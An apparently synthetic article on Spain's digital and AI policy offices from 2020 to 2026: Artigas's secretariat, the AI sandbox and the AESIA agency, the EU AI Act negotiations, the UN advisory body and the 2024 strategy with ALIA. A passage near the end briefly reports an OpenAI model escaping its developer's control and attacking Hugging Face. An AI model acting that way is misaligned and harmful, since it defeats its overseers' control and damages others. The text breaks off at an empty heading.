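# Pedro Sánchez's digital ministry appointments: Calviño, Artigas, Escrivá and Óscar López

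## The state secretariat under Calviño and Artigas, 2020 to 2023

Pedro Sánchez, a Socialist, became prime minister of Spain in June 2018. In January 2020 he placed digital policy, including artificial intelligence (AI), in a new state secretariat inside the economy ministry. Nadia Calviño was economy minister, and Carme Artigas was her secretary of state for AI. In November 2023 Sánchez gave digital policy its own ministry, led first by José Luis Escrivá and then by Óscar López.

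Under the Government Act (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1997), Spain's prime minister can create, change and abolish ministries and state secretariats by royal decree, a government regulation on which parliament does not vote. The Council of Ministers, Spain's cabinet, consists of the prime minister, any deputy prime ministers and the ministers. A secretary of state ranks directly below a minister, runs one policy area under that minister's direction, and attends the cabinet only when summoned. Secretaries of state sit on the commission that reviews most cabinet business beforehand, but that commission cannot make decisions for the government. In practice, Artigas could prepare a decree, but Calviño had to take it to the cabinet. Foreign reporters sometimes missed the difference. In *MWC 2021*, a Euronews report from the Barcelona mobile congress, Davies (2021) twice called Artigas a minister,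 which she never was.

Digital policy had already changed ministries twice. In November 2016 Sánchez's conservative predecessor, Mariano Rajoy, created a Ministry of Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda. *Real Decreto 903/2017, de 13 de octubre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2017) lists its remit as energy, tourism, telecommunications and the information society. *Real Decreto 516/2016, de 18 de noviembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2016) appointed José María Lassalle secretary of state for the information society and digital agenda, under the minister, Álvaro Nadal. Sánchez broke up that ministry in 2018 and moved digital policy to the Ministry of Economy and Business. There it came under one of two state secretariats, the State Secretariat for Digital Progress (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2018), which, like the 2016 offices, did not have AI in its title.

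### The design of January 2020

After forming a coalition in January 2020, Sánchez reorganized the cabinet into 22 ministries. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 2/2020, de 12 de enero* (2020) abolished the Digital Progress secretariat and turned the economy ministry into the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation. Article 16 made the ministry responsible for economic policy, telecommunications and the information society and, in a separate paragraph, for digital transformation and the "development and promotion" of AI. The ministry took on a supervisory role in AI only later.

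Three state secretariats reported to the minister. Ana de la Cueva kept the one for the economy. The other two split the old digital portfolio, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation's *The Government strengthens the area of digital transformation with two new Secretariats* (2020). Roberto Sánchez, until then director-general of telecommunications, took networks. His urgent task was to clear radio spectrum by 30 June 2020 so that the state could auction it for 5G. Artigas took the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA, from its Spanish initials). She also received the General Secretariat of Digital Administration, which digitises the central administration and had until then belonged to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Public Function.

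Much of SEDIA came from that transfer. The amended text of the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 403/2020, de 25 de febrero* (2020) sets out a structure covering areas from electronic public services and the government's data centres to cybersecurity for private firms. The secretary of state also chairs Red.es, the public company for digital programmes, and oversees INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute. AI was a fairly small part of this at first. The government added a directorate-general for digitalisation and AI only in March 2021, through the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Real Decreto 147/2021, de 9 de marzo* (2021).

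Calviño was an economist and lawyer who had spent twelve years at the European Commission, finally as its director-general for the budget, before Sánchez made her economy minister in 2018. She entered the 2020 cabinet as third deputy prime minister, rose to second in March 2021 and to first in July 2021, and left at the end of 2023 to head the European Investment Bank. Her ministry chaired the cabinet committee for economic affairs, which checks other ministries' policies against the government's economic line, and it handled economic talks with the EU. Her rank and her ministry's powers were a considerable asset to Artigas, who as a secretary of state had no cabinet seat.

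EU money strengthened the position further. Spain devoted 30 per cent of its pandemic recovery fund to digitalisation, according to Davies, and the national AI strategy became part of Component 16 of the recovery plan. Calviño did not control the fund alone, since other ministries ran their own parts of the plan, but she was both answerable for AI and able to explain to Brussels why Spain was spending on it. Her ministry also handled the treasury, public debt, banking rules and insurance, which competed for her attention.

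Artigas had made her career mostly in business. She trained as a chemical engineer in Barcelona, worked at Procter & Gamble and Ericsson's European venture capital fund, and ran business incubators for Barcelona's city council. She then co-founded Synergic Partners, a big-data company. Santander's profile *Carme Artigas* records that Telefónica bought the company in 2015 and that she stayed on as chief executive to integrate it into the group. By contrast, when the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation (2020) completed its management team that February, five of the six officials whose careers it described belonged to the same elite corps of state economists, and the sixth was a state lawyer.

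### A strategy and a charter

Sánchez presented the secretariat's first large product, the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA), in December 2020, with 600 million euros of public investment for 2021 to 2023. Artigas then travelled to promote it. At CiTIUS, the research centre for intelligent technologies at the University of Santiago de Compostela, she grouped the challenges of AI into technological, ethical, regulatory and social, and said the government would support green, ethical and humanistic AI. She also promised a network of excellence made up of a few specialised centres, and said the call for applicants would come within two or three months.

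ENIA was a spending plan with a statement of aims, and it had legal force only through the grants and decrees that carried it out. Artigas described one such programme in a 2021 interview with del Amo, *Spain will be a paradise for 'start-ups'*. It consisted of five "missions" in AI research, for agriculture, energy, the environment, health and employment. Each had 10 million euros, and subsidies covered 65 to 80 per cent of the cost. To apply, a consortium needed a large company, five small or medium-sized ones, a research centre and a centre for transferring results to industry. Five more missions were to follow in the first half of 2022. Artigas put the plan to digitise small and medium-sized firms at 4.75 billion euros, about eight times ENIA's budget. Many of those firms had fewer than five workers, and she was at least as worried about whether they could issue an electronic invoice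 as about whether they used AI.

The Digital Rights Charter of 2021 was a declaration from the start, with no legal force. It lists 25 rights and has sections on AI and neurotechnology. Some experts regretted that it wasn't binding, and del Amo raised this with Artigas. She replied that the Charter, like the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, set out principles to guide all later laws. She added that it was already inspiring a European declaration of digital rights.

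Artigas in effect conceded the point. Someone whom an algorithm had treated unfairly could not sue under the Charter. As an example of a Spanish rule against algorithmic discrimination, she cited the Rider Law, which came from the Labour Ministry and obliges employers to disclose the criteria their algorithms use to assess workers. Two years later, the Charter gained a small place in a binding text when the government made agreement with it one of the criteria for admitting companies to its AI testing scheme.

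Del Amo also asked whether it was time to call Radar Covid a failure. Few people had downloaded the contact-tracing phone app, which the secretariat had made available to the regions. Artigas denied that it had failed. She said that it reached 18 per cent of people in the regions that used it, but that only half the regions did, and that its 55,000 alerts had done the work of 50,000 human contact tracers. The comparison with tracers is flawed, because each tracer follows many cases while an alert concerns only one. Her argument about the regions is better, because Spain's 17 autonomous communities run health care and each decided whether to connect the app to its own system. The secretariat could supply the app but had no authority to make them use it.

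### Views on regulation and risk

The same interview gives the fullest account of Artigas's views on regulating AI before the European negotiations made it her main work. "You cannot over-regulate something that has yet to be developed," she said, but she also thought a government could not let technology run free as in the Wild West. She favored regulating by risk as a middle way. If a supplier and a customer were both content and nobody faced discrimination, she saw no reason to open the black box.

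Critics had attacked the European Commission's draft AI regulation for raising the possibility that companies could audit their own algorithms. Artigas answered that Spain needed an independent organisation to audit algorithms, and ENIA already provided for a quality seal for them. She would not yet say how such an audit should work, because nobody understood the inner workings of some systems well enough. Of the dangers, she talked most about bias, which she attributed to skewed training data and development teams whose members were too alike. Elsewhere she spoke mainly of opportunity. She told Davies that one goal was to put Spain at the forefront of Spanish-language technology, and that technology was a means that had to keep people at the centre.

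The best evidence of Calviño's views is the texts she proposed to the cabinet. In the preamble to the testing scheme's decree, the government described AI as a disruptive technology that could raise productivity and growth but also carried risks of discrimination, misuse of personal data, and serious harm to health or safety. It endorsed the European approach of regulating high-risk applications rather than the technology itself. This is close to Artigas's position, though the language is drier. Both women treated AI risk as a matter of rights and product safety, and neither the interview nor the decree discusses a loss of control over very capable systems.

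### The AI sandbox

An AI sandbox is a supervised scheme in which companies test their systems against legal requirements before full enforcement. Artigas volunteered Spain for one early, when no other country had offered. In 2021 she told del Amo that her office was completing an agreement with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, for Spain to test the draft European regulation with industry. She said a regulation could be very well written and still have nothing to do with what companies were able to do.

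The pilot began in 2022, but pre-registration for companies did not open until October 2023 (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, *Open the pre-registration process for the participation of entities and experts*, 2023). The cabinet approved the legal basis on 7 November, when the EU institutions were still negotiating the regulation that the scheme was meant to test, according to the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2023).

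The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) sets out the procedure:

- The secretary of state publishes a call, and providers of AI systems have at most twenty working days to apply. They must be resident or permanently established in Spain, or belong to a group that a Spanish-based member represents.
- SEDIA's officials assess each system for innovation, social impact, transparency, maturity and so on, with a preference for start-ups and smaller firms. They admit only one system per provider.
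- The chosen companies receive preliminary guides, apply the requirements to their systems and then assess their own compliance.
- SEDIA uses what they report to correct the guides, and publishes the final versions for everyone.

The scheme accepted high-risk systems, such as safety components in regulated products, as well as general-purpose systems and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The government included general-purpose systems because others could easily turn them into high-risk ones. The scheme excluded military systems, subliminal manipulation, social scoring and, with exceptions for certain police purposes, live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces.

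The decree had little legal effect. Participation was voluntary and unpaid. A favourable self-assessment had no effect outside the scheme and did not replace any certification that a product needed under other laws. The decree was to lapse once the European regulation took effect in Spain. The scheme gave companies practice and provided the state with a set of guides. In Pinsent Masons' *Spain legislates for first EU AI Act regulatory sandbox*, the lawyers Paloma Bru and Lidia Vidal read the decree as a sign that the government wanted a leading role in promoting AI innovation, which seems fair. The competition authority, the CNMC, had examined the draft in July in its *Informe sobre el PRD que establece un entorno controlado de pruebas* (2023). In the final preamble, the government maintained that the scheme gave participants no competitive advantage because the results would be public.

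The decree's main weakness was its timing. It used the position that EU member states had adopted in November 2022 as its standard, so companies would be practising for a text that negotiators were still changing. It also came from a caretaker government, which had stayed on with limited powers after the July 2023 election and could go beyond ordinary business only for reasons of urgency or general interest. In the preamble, the ministers cited that rule and a 2022 law under which test environments of this kind serve an overriding general interest. Thirteen days after the cabinet meeting, Sánchez signed another decree, which reorganised the ministry responsible for the scheme.

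### A supervisor before the law

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) had the firmest legal basis of anything the secretariat produced, and the longest road to it. The main steps are in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023):

- In December 2021 the budget law for 2022 authorised the government to promote a law creating the agency. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that the same budget set money aside for it.
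- On 5 December 2022 the cabinet chose A Coruña, in Galicia, as the seat, under a new procedure for spreading state bodies around the country. The city offered a building, La Terraza, and this counted in its favour.
- On 21 December 2022 came the Start-ups Act, which provided for the agency's creation and also supplied the legal basis for the sandbox.
- On 22 August 2023 the cabinet, again a caretaker one, approved the statute under an urgent procedure that it had begun in June.

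The AI regulator was included in the start-up bill because a state agency needs an act of parliament and Calviño's ministry was already steering that bill through. Artigas told del Amo that eleven ministries were involved in the bill, each with its own point of view. She also had to defend a compromise with the Treasury, whose anti-fraud wording some founders read as a ban on starting a second company.

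The statute gave AESIA the power to inspect AI systems and impose penalties, but the penalties depended on European rules that did not exist yet. Health and labour authorities kept their existing powers over AI in medicines, medical products and the workplace. The government said it was creating the agency early to prepare for the draft regulation, which would oblige every member state to name a supervisory authority. Until then, AESIA would supervise companies that volunteered, award quality seals, and promote sandboxes and training.

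That defence is reasonable so long as the country uses the head start. The statute allowed three months from its entry into force to form the governing council, which was to appoint a director at its first session. ESMARTCITY (2023) reported the council's membership, with Artigas as chair, on 13 December 2023, about ten days after that deadline. The Boletín Oficial del Estado (2024) published the council's appointment of Ignacio Belda as director only in June 2024, after Artigas had left the government.

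Artigas had said in 2021 that an auditor of algorithms must be independent. The statute guarantees the agency technical independence and autonomy in its management. But it also makes the secretary of state for AI, whose job was to promote AI in Spain, president of the body that would police it. The president has a casting vote and, together with four ministry representatives, holds five of the nine seats on the governing council. The minister appoints every member except the president. The council chooses the director, but only from candidates the president proposes.

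## Artigas in the EU AI Act talks and at the United Nations

When Spain took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in July 2023, the AI Act, which Artigas wanted to test in her sandbox, was entering its last stage. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had set its position in November 2022, and the European Parliament had voted on its own in June 2023. Spain made the Act a priority and aimed for a final text by the end of the year, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*.

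Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate such texts in closed meetings called trilogues. The country that holds the Council presidency drafts compromises and speaks for all 27 governments. Artigas did this for the AI Act in talks with Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. In the middle of the talks, her secretariat moved to Escrivá's new ministry.

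Artigas was the lead negotiator, as Santander calls her, but she could offer only what the other governments had authorised. Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reports that the member states' ambassadors approved her revised mandate on 1 December, five days before the final round. Their governments also had to accept the result. Under the Council's voting rules, four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent between them, so they needed only one more state to block it.

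### The dispute over general-purpose models

The constitutional lawyer Presno Linera (2023) points out in *La propuesta de «Ley de Inteligencia Artificial» europea* that the Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not mention foundation models. The Council fixed its position five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time Parliament voted, millions of people were using chatbots, and Parliament's version defined foundation models and placed duties on all of them.

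At the trilogue of 24 October, the negotiators seemed to have reached a compromise. Parliament gave up on uniform rules for every model, and both sides turned to a tiered system with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. Most of the companies affected would be non-European, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). On 5 November, Spain presented a draft with stricter criteria and rules for "high-impact" models. The presidency also proposed abolishing exemptions for open-source models, whose code anyone can download (Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*).

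Five days later Germany, France and Italy came out strongly against rules for models, calling for codes of conduct instead, and the talks stalled. Their argument had some force, because the whole Act sorted AI by use, and a model has no particular use until somebody builds it into a product. France and Germany also each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that was trying to catch up with American companies. But a firm selling an AI product often can't inspect or repair the model underneath. If the law regulated only products, a hospital supplier that built on someone else's model would carry the legal duty, while the developer kept the information needed to meet it.

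A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress. On 5 December Artigas told a meeting of EU ministers that the governments had aligned their positions and that "we have enough flexibility to discuss with Parliament" (Eunews). The final round began at 3 p.m. the next day, and the negotiators reached a provisional deal on AI models before taking a break after 22 hours.

The final regulation has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

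The law separates the tiers by the amount of computation used in training. It presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. A company can estimate its computation before training starts, but nobody can reliably measure a model's abilities in advance. Training methods improve, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was above it two years ago. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

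Reporters at the time disagreed about who had won. During the talks, Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* placed the provisional text close to a Commission compromise, halfway between Spain's tiers and the codes of conduct that the three big states wanted. After the deal, Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The earlier reading fits the final law better. The law has the tiers Spain had proposed and the binding duties Parliament wanted, and companies can still use codes of practice to show that they comply. Spain lost on open source, because providers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

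### Police and biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Parliament had voted to ban all live use of it in public spaces. The governments wanted their police to keep it for serious cases, and Artigas had to argue for their position regardless of her own views. Her own sandbox decree already contained police exceptions of this kind. During the last round, the Council was open to some concessions on prohibited practices but, as Agence Europe reported, wanted to concede as little as possible on those involving security.

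The law as adopted bans live identification by police in public spaces, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in a list of serious crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, the police may start at once and request approval within 24 hours. A member state that wants these exceptions has to write them into national law, and it can choose narrower ones or none. Police can also search recorded footage, under looser conditions.

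The governments got most of what they wanted here. Parliament secured other bans in the same negotiation, including bans on systems that read employees' or pupils' emotions and on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet.

### The deal and its critics

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement around midnight on Friday 8 December, with three weeks of Spain's presidency left. Artigas called it "a historical achievement, and a huge milestone towards the future". Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) notes that observers had doubted whether the institutions could finish in time, or even before the European elections of June 2024. Santander credits Artigas with securing the Act's approval, which is slightly inaccurate because she secured the agreement that formal votes confirmed in March and May 2024, under Belgium's presidency.

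Emmanuel Macron complained within days that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. Artigas answers such criticism by arguing that rules help adoption. At an industry meeting in Santander in September 2024, she said that the law created certainty and gave consumers and citizens grounds for trust. She also said that more than 60 countries had followed Europe's path, including China and the United States (Newsbook's *Hay que garantizar que los beneficios de la IA impacten* (2024)). Her claim about those two countries is hard to accept, because China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the EU had a deal, and the United States had no comparable federal law.

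The bargain lasted less than three years in its original form. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and Parliament approved the resulting deal on 16 June 2026. During the negotiations, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) relayed a warning that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the 2023 talks. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, urged Parliament to reject the deal, arguing that the digital rulebook would otherwise stay open to pressure whenever a safeguard became inconvenient. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) took the opposite side, arguing that the changes were mostly cosmetic, that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were still too heavy, and that Brussels had only gained time.

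### The UN advisory body

Artigas left the government in December 2023 but remained co-chair of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a post she had taken up six weeks before the AI Act deal. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the body for twelve months from 26 October 2023. He chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. The other co-chair was James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google.

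The members served in a personal capacity, though that description did not quite fit either chair. One was a Google executive, and the other was negotiating the EU AI Act on behalf of 27 governments during the body's first weeks. The other members included senior people from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, as well as academics, officials and campaigners.

The final report, United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), starts from a count of who takes part in existing efforts. The members looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 African states. From this the members drew their case for working through the UN, where all of those countries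 have a seat. They made seven recommendations:

1. An independent scientific panel, modelled partly on the UN's climate panel. Volunteer experts would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and special reports when new dangers emerged.
2. A policy dialogue between governments, companies and civil society, twice a year. One meeting would deal more with opportunities and the other more with risks. States could also share, voluntarily, AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.
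3. An exchange for technical standards. Three groups of standards bodies had published 58 AI standards by 2022 and 117 by the middle of 2024, yet they had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and look for gaps.
4. A network of training centres to give officials, researchers and entrepreneurs in poorer countries access to expertise, computing and data.
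5. A global fund, in money and in kind, for countries that could not afford these things themselves.
6. A common framework for AI training data, with shared principles on how to handle and exchange it.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General, to hold the rest together.

The members discussed an international AI agency but did not propose one. They left the option open because governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks grew more serious. Their other findings partly explain why they waited. Standards bodies did not yet agree on what "safety" meant, so an inspectorate would have had no agreed definition to work from. The members also wrote that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. They treated this as a reason to build shared scientific knowledge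 first, though it could also be an argument for stronger powers.

The report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. An advisory body also could not create an agency with binding powers, because that would have required governments to agree on a treaty.

The text gives mixed evidence on whether having someone from Google in the chair made the body go easy on companies. The members wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the technology sector "cannot be justified", and they complained that compliance with existing principles often depended on voluntarism. But none of the seven recommendations obliges a company to do anything, and incident reporting is also voluntary. The UN's weak powers explain this at least as well as industry influence does, since the UN could not have imposed duties on Google whoever the members were.

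### The panel and the dialogue

The body published its report on 19 September 2024, days before world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future. The compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, included a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the body's recommendations "provided inspiration" for the compact.

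The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the panel as the direct product of the advisory body's work. Spain made an early offer to host it. On 22 April 2026 Sánchez opened a session in the Congress of Deputies in Madrid and called for AI "governed by common rules for all". La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the session as the panel's first meeting, but the members had already met online, where Guterres welcomed them (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). In his speech, Sánchez (2026) correctly called Madrid the first in-person meeting.

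In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary findings were ready just in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which Spain and Costa Rica had promoted. The advisory body had imagined this order, with scientists reporting their findings before governments discussed them.

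Óscar López, by then the minister, represented Spain at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. His programme included the plenary and two side events. One was about open language models and linguistic diversity. The other, organised by Spain, was about protecting children from manipulation, harmful content and sexual or other exploitation through deepfakes and similar tools (Europa Press' *Óscar López participa en el primer Diálogo Global de la ONU* (2026)). Both subjects were close to his ministry's work at home. The dialogue was meant to build a common understanding among governments and could not bind them.

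### Artigas's views after government

Artigas became a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre for international affairs. She also became an operating partner at the Spanish private equity firm Nazca Capital, where she chairs the technology committee. She therefore comments on AI companies as a former regulator who also works for investors.

Her tone towards the industry had hardened by September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 per cent, and an OpenAI model got out of control and attacked the company Hugging Face. *La veritat que s'amaga darrere del pànic* (Frisach, 2026) describes executives calling for a halt. Artigas discussed the alarm on Catalan television on 14 September and published an article in elDiario.es the same evening. Its title, *La IA se ha caído de un guindo* (Artigas,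 2026), uses a Spanish idiom for someone who claims to have only just noticed the obvious. She argued that the industry had known about the risks of its products for years and had spent those years avoiding supervision.

Her own negotiation provides evidence for this. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied Brussels to soften the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured the world asking for regulation. The charge fits people like Coxon less well, since employees who resign did not decide on the lobbying. It also leaves open what a supervisor should do about a model that its own developer cannot control, a problem the AI Act addresses with testing and incident reports.

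A month later, at the Foro La Toja, a yearly conference in Galicia, she told Clara Esteban García of *Agenda Pública* that the great right AI threatened was the freedom to form one's own opinion. In 2021 she had worried most about bias. Manipulation of what people think is a broader worry, but she still described the danger as one to citizens' rights, even though much of the debate over the preceding month had been about human extinction.

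In the same interview, she answered the objection that Europe cannot regulate American companies whose models and data centres it needs. "We depend on the energy companies and we also regulate them," she said. The comparison is only partly valid, because an electricity company has its power stations and cables inside the country that regulates it, while an AI developer can withhold a model from Europe and still sell it elsewhere. Artigas seems aware of this difference, because she also wanted the EU to decide which parts of the AI supply chain it should control itself, with energy and industrial data as the top priorities.

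## Escrivá and the separate digital ministry, November 2023 to September 2024

Parliament re-elected Sánchez on 16 November 2023, during the AI Act talks, and four days later he split Calviño's ministry in two. *Real Decreto 829/2023, de 20 de noviembre* (2023), published in the official gazette (BOE), left her with a Ministry of Economy, Commerce and Business and created a Ministry of Digital Transformation for José Luis Escrivá. The new ministry's remit for digital policy was much the same as in 2020, so Escrivá gained no new power over AI. But digital policy was now the only responsibility of a cabinet minister, who could take digital decrees to the cabinet himself.

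Escrivá was an economist who had worked at the Bank of Spain, run the monetary policy division of the European Central Bank and been chief economist of the bank BBVA. In 2014 he became the first head of AIReF, the independent authority that monitors Spain's public finances. Sánchez made him minister for social security and migration in 2020, and he spent much of that term on a pension reform. Like Calviño, he had not made his career in technology.

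### What moved and what stayed behind

The cabinet settled the details on 5 December in *Real Decreto 1009/2023, de 5 de diciembre* (BOE, 2023). Escrivá received SEDIA, the telecommunications secretariat, the General Secretariat of Digital Administration and a special commissioner for the "new economy of language", a programme to build an industry around Spanish. Calviño kept the treasury, economic policy, macroeconomic analysis and insurance, and took on foreign trade.

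Digital policy lost its link to those economic departments and passed from Calviño, the first deputy prime minister, to Escrivá, an ordinary minister. Under the same decree, a deputy prime minister who runs a ministry may have nine advisers, while an ordinary minister may have five and a lower-ranking chief of staff. The new ministry did not yet have its own administrative services, so Calviño's officials kept providing them. Ministers had ruled out extra spending on the new departments and told them to redistribute existing staff and money.

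EU finance ministers chose Calviño in December as president of the European Investment Bank, and her departure from the government at the end of the month changed the digital ministry again. Carlos Cuerpo, until then head of the treasury, succeeded her at the economy ministry. The finance minister, María Jesús Montero, became first deputy prime minister but gave up responsibility for the civil service, which Sánchez added to Escrivá's portfolio in BOE's *Real Decreto 1230/2023, de 29 de diciembre* (2023). His department became the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service, with three state secretariats instead of two.

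The merger had a rationale, since putting a public service online usually means changing how officials work, and one minister could now do both. The government also used BOE's *Real Decreto 210/2024, de 27 de febrero* (2024) to end a 1987 arrangement under which the finance and public administration ministries shared powers over state personnel. But the merger made Escrivá responsible for the state's workforce as well as its AI policy, ending the ministry devoted solely to digital affairs after less than six weeks.

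The February decree moved the General Secretariat of Digital Administration, which had made up much of Artigas's secretariat in 2020, from SEDIA to the new civil service secretariat. SEDIA kept Red.es, INCIBE and AESIA, and gained a directorate-general for data and another for advanced technologies and the language economy. It was now more focused on AI and industry than it had been under Artigas, and had less control over the government's own computers.

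Escrivá chose his chief of staff, Mayte Ledo, to run it, and the cabinet appointed her on 9 January 2024. She was an economist who had held several senior posts at BBVA, where she was responsible for costs and investments, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Clara Mapelli and Mayte Ledo, new Secretaries of State* (2024). Ledo had Escrivá's confidence and a background much like his, which made for a close team, but she added little technical experience to the leadership, whereas Artigas had founded a data company and knew the European negotiations first-hand.

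### The AI Strategy of 2024

On 14 May 2024 the cabinet approved a successor to ENIA, the strategy of 2020. The government promised 1.5 billion euros for 2024 and 2025, on top of 600 million already mobilised, with most of the money coming from the EU recovery fund (Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Government approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024)). The plan had three parts: building capacity, spreading the use of AI in companies and government, and making AI "transparent, ethical and humanistic". The full text, the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024*, includes a list of funds and deadlines. These are the main lines:

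| Line | Funds, 2024–2025 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona | €55–90 million | End of 2025 |
| Language data, models and their evaluation (ALIA) | About €10 million | First model in summer 2024 |
| Scholarships and other support for AI talent | €160 million | End of 2025 |
| AI networks by sector, and specialised models for companies | €300 million, from EU regional funds | End of 2025 |
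| AI in the central administration | €21 million | Innovation lab by end of 2024 |
| Digital tools and consultancy for small firms | Up to €650 million | End of 2024 |
| Next Tech, an investment fund for AI companies | €400 million | Mid-2026 |

Around two thirds of the money was for small firms and the investment fund. Much of that went through existing programmes, such as the Digital Kit, which the government expanded to include AI products. The strategy was therefore less new than its headline figure suggested, though Spain had good reason to spend on adoption because its small firms barely used AI. Companies were also to have a fifth of MareNostrum 5's capacity.

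Escrivá's foreword is the fullest statement of his views. He compared AI's effects with those of the great industrial revolutions and expected a notable rise in productivity and growth across many sectors. He was much vaguer about risks, writing of "challenges and uncertainties" and of a world in which machines as well as people would make decisions. He wanted society to settle by broad consensus which decisions each should make. He thought technology, the economy, social demands and the law developed together, and rejected the idea that AI was an outside force that somebody had to "humanise" by adding ethics afterwards.

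That is an economist's account of AI, reasonable but incomplete. Artigas had talked about bias and who should audit an algorithm, while Escrivá was more interested in how a country could absorb a large technological shock without losing public consent, a problem he knew from pensions. He did not suggest how to reach a consensus when companies abroad were making most of the decisions.

Deep in the strategy, his officials went further than he did and gave AESIA the job of studying "frontier AI", meaning present or future systems that could be extremely powerful, ethically troubling or socially harmful. The agency was to follow research, help create standards and monitoring, and work with the British and American AI safety institutes. But the officials set aside no budget or staff for this work. One of the research centres they named as a model, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had closed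 the month before.

### The origin of ALIA

The most original part of the strategy was ALIA, a family of open language models in Spanish and the co-official languages. Sánchez had announced a Spanish model at the Barcelona mobile congress in February 2024. In April, Escrivá signed a memorandum with Darío Gil, the head of IBM Research, to develop large and small models together (Newsbook, 2024).

According to the strategy, Spanish usually made up less than 5 per cent of the text used to train large language models. ALIA's developers aimed for more than 20 per cent in Spanish and the co-official languages together, hoping for fewer biases and better results. They already had about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 36 European languages. A larger share of Spanish does not guarantee a better model, because size and training methods also matter, and commercial models were already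 fluent in Spanish. The argument for ALIA is stronger for Basque or Galician, because American companies have little commercial reason to collect text in those languages.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center was to do the work in stages:

1. In the third quarter of 2024 it would train base models, which can continue a text but do not reliably follow instructions.
2. In the fourth quarter it would train the same models on questions and answers, so that they could carry out requests.
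3. In 2025 it would build "Iberian" models, limited to Spanish, Portuguese and the co-official languages, alongside a second multilingual generation.

The planned models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Models of up to 170 billion parameters were planned for after engineers had upgraded MareNostrum 5. The ten million euros for ALIA did not include the supercomputer, but it was still very little compared with what the leading companies spent. The Royal Spanish Academy and its counterparts for the other languages would check the models' use of language, and the National Library would contribute its collections.

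AESIA would check the models' transparency and reliability, although Ledo, who led the ALIA project, also presided over the agency.

In its strategy, the government promised a first model in the summer of 2024, but it did not announce the publication of the first ALIA models until January 2025, according to ESMARTCITY (2025).

### AESIA starts work

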